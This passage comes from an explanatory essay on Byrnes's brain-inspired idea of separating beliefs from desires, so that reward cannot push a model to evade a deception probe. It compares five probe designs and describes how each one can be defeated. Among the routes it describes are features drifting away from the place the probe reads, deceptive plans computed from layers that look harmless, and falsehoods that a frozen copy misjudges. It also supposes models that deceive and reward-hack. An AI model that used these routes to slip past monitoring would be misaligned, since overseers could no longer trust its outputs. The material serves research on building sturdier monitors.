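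*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar problem for a model that has finished training. The model can't easily move its concept of a cat away from a penalized location, but it may still reach the same conclusions by using related subconcepts that the probe doesn't detect.

### Attention as a way around

Reward can also change beliefs indirectly, because it influences what people look at, and they learn from what they see. In Byrnes's example, a person wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about what they are doing. They then come to believe it sincerely through ordinary learning.

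Byrnes conjectures that compassion has the same weakness. Thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant. Helping the friend relieves the feeling, but so does looking away. The wish to avoid the feeling can also motivate people to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, less than a person or doing fine. He makes a parallel argument about the desire for approval. A person whose friends disapprove of a hobby may stop mentioning it or find new friends, and powerful people may surround themselves with flatterers.

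Byrnes tries to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that people enjoy imagining how others would admire their compassion, and that anxiety can hold attention regardless of reward, as an itch does. A parent whose child has missed curfew keeps imagining accidents, even though each thought is unpleasant. Love and other social drives may also contribute. These explanations fit everyday experience, but Byrnes offers no experiments to support them.

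A simple calculation suggests that the incentive to look away exists because the reward depends only on what a person is currently thinking about. Suppose someone believes there is a 60 percent chance that a friend is ill, and thinking about it brings a penalty equal to that probability, 0.6. If they telephone, they have a 60 percent chance of bad news, with a penalty of 1, and a 40 percent chance of good news, with no penalty. The average penalty is still 0.6, so avoiding the call gains nothing as long as the 60 percent is accurate. But if they don't think about the friend at all, the penalty is 0.

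Engineers might be able to weaken this incentive in an artificial system by reading its beliefs about a fixed set of questions at regular intervals, whatever it was working on. They would still have to prevent it from choosing one-sided evidence.

*Valence & Beliefs* also describes a more direct route from reward to beliefs, which Byrnes doesn't discuss in the February essay. He thinks the brain treats valence as another sense to predict, like sight and hearing, so people form concepts partly around what they like and dislike. For example, someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may insist that Scientology isn't really a religion.

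If this is right, reward does send a learning signal into the belief weights. Unlike the probe penalty, this signal favors predicting valence accurately and does not directly favor a lower probe score. In the example above, it would train the belief system to distinguish falsehoods from omissions, because they bring opposite rewards. It would not reinforce the "misled user" part of the representation, which does not predict the reward by itself. Other predictions, such as what the misled user will do next, would help preserve that part, but a probe that relied on it would have less protection than the simple two-rule picture implies.

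Byrnes expects future AI systems to have the same weakness. He guesses that there is no practical way to build a highly capable system whose desires don't affect its beliefs, although a smart one might learn habits that correct for most of the distortion.

### Whether the brain's reader is robust

A commenter under Byrnes's essay suggested a simpler explanation for compassion, which is that the brain may read beliefs about other people reliably because an accurate model of their feelings is useful for many purposes. On this view, separating beliefs from desires matters less, and engineers should look for ways to make a readable representation useful for the model's task.

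Byrnes replied that the reading isn't very robust even in humans, and that it would be hopeless without the separation. He also argued that the usefulness of knowing that a friend is angry keeps the belief accurate, but doesn't keep it connected to the innate reaction.

His example is a conjecture about some autistic adults, which he hints may be controversial. He thinks their innate social reactions, such as arousal from eye contact, can be so strong that they learn early in life to avoid triggering these reactions. They may then understand that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction that other people have. If he is right, a person can have the learned belief without the innate reaction. The example is weak evidence for this because other things could explain the same behavior.

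Another commenter doubted that the brain can read beliefs this way for anything as complicated as other people's mental states, but found the idea plausible for spatial tasks, where the brain could track an object in its internal model and reward moving it. Concern for a distant friend might instead be a learned desire that needs no reward when the belief occurs.

One answer comes from *Social drives 1*, where Byrnes holds that the brain continually updates desires and quickly unlearns any that stop predicting reward. A lasting concern for distant friends would therefore need continued reward. The disagreement is over how quickly people lose a learned concern when nothing reinforces it, and Byrnes cites no measurements of this. The February essay also cites no evidence for its claim that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places.

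### Making the separation in a language model

A language model has no obvious division between beliefs and desires. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that pretraining produced. Byrnes calls this a "huge disanalogy" between language models and brains.

One commenter suggested using gradient routing so that rewards that depend on a probe update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such parameters may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. Developers might have to impose this structure during pretraining, or might be able to find suitable parameters afterwards. Even then, training might still produce a model that defeats the probe, though less directly.

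A crude version of Byrnes's design would put the probe at layer 20, let reward update only the layers above it, and train the lower layers only to predict text. Reward could then no longer change the probe's reading of a given text. But the upper layers could compute a deceptive plan from information that looks harmless at layer 20, and the probe would miss it. The design works only if the plan itself appears in the part of the network that the probe reads.

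Another commenter described a method that leaves the weights unchanged. An automated process repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt to earn more reward, and developers then read the final prompt to see what the process has learned. The model's knowledge stays in the fixed weights, while the effects of the reward appear in ordinary English. The developers must wait until the end to judge the prompt, because penalizing suspicious wording along the way would favor prompts that conceal it. The method also requires the prompt to remain as clear to people as it is to the model, which may not hold for much more capable systems.

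No published experiment appears to have tested Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires under a probe penalty. A test could build on existing reinforcement-learning agents that learn a predictive model of their environment separately from the policy that uses it. The programming problems that Wong and colleagues used would suit this test well. If the separation works, the probe's scores on identical text should change no more with the penalty than without it. If the problem described in Byrnes's correction is serious in practice, the model should still learn whatever forms of reward hacking the probe misses.

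### Five designs compared

The brain-like design differs from the engineering methods mainly in which weights the reward can change. In the table, "frozen probe" means a probe that reads the model being trained.

| Design | Source of labels | Response to drift | Does pressure reach the representation? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Labeled examples collected before training | None; the probe goes out of date | Yes, directly through the loss or as a side effect of the reward | The feature leaves the place the probe reads, and the behavior continues |
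| Refitted probe | Old examples run through the current model, or new labels | Follows the feature at each refit | Yes, and against each new probe in turn | The feature may become unreadable to linear probes |
| Anchoring | Contrast data, or labels for a location chosen in advance | Holds the feature near a known place | Yes, but another training term opposes movement | The model may encode its own outputs differently from the labeled data |
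| Frozen copy | Labeled examples run through the copy | The copy does not drift | No | The trained model writes falsehoods that the copy misjudges |
| Brain-like design | Innate circuits that respond to simple cues | The predictor keeps learning while labels arrive | Not directly, but through attention, choice of situations and perhaps the prediction of valence | Reward reinforces plans that escape the reader, and looking away |

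The frozen copy most closely matches Byrnes's design. In both, reward cannot directly change the probe's output for a given input, but it can reinforce whatever the probe scores incorrectly. Cundy and Gleave's evasive models show that this can be a serious problem.

The frozen copy has this protection because it no longer learns, but that also means it can miss lies about anything the model learns later. In Byrnes's design, the belief system keeps learning, so the relevant belief would at least be available to the reader.

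Developers could update the copy by replacing it with the current model, but this would also bring in any changes the reward had made to the representation. Or they could keep training the copy to predict new text, never give it the reward, and refit the probe as the copy drifts. This would imitate Byrnes's separation with two networks. However, the copy would still receive only the other model's text, so the probe would miss a deceptive plan that left no trace there. In the brain as Byrnes describes it, plans form in the same network that the reader reads.
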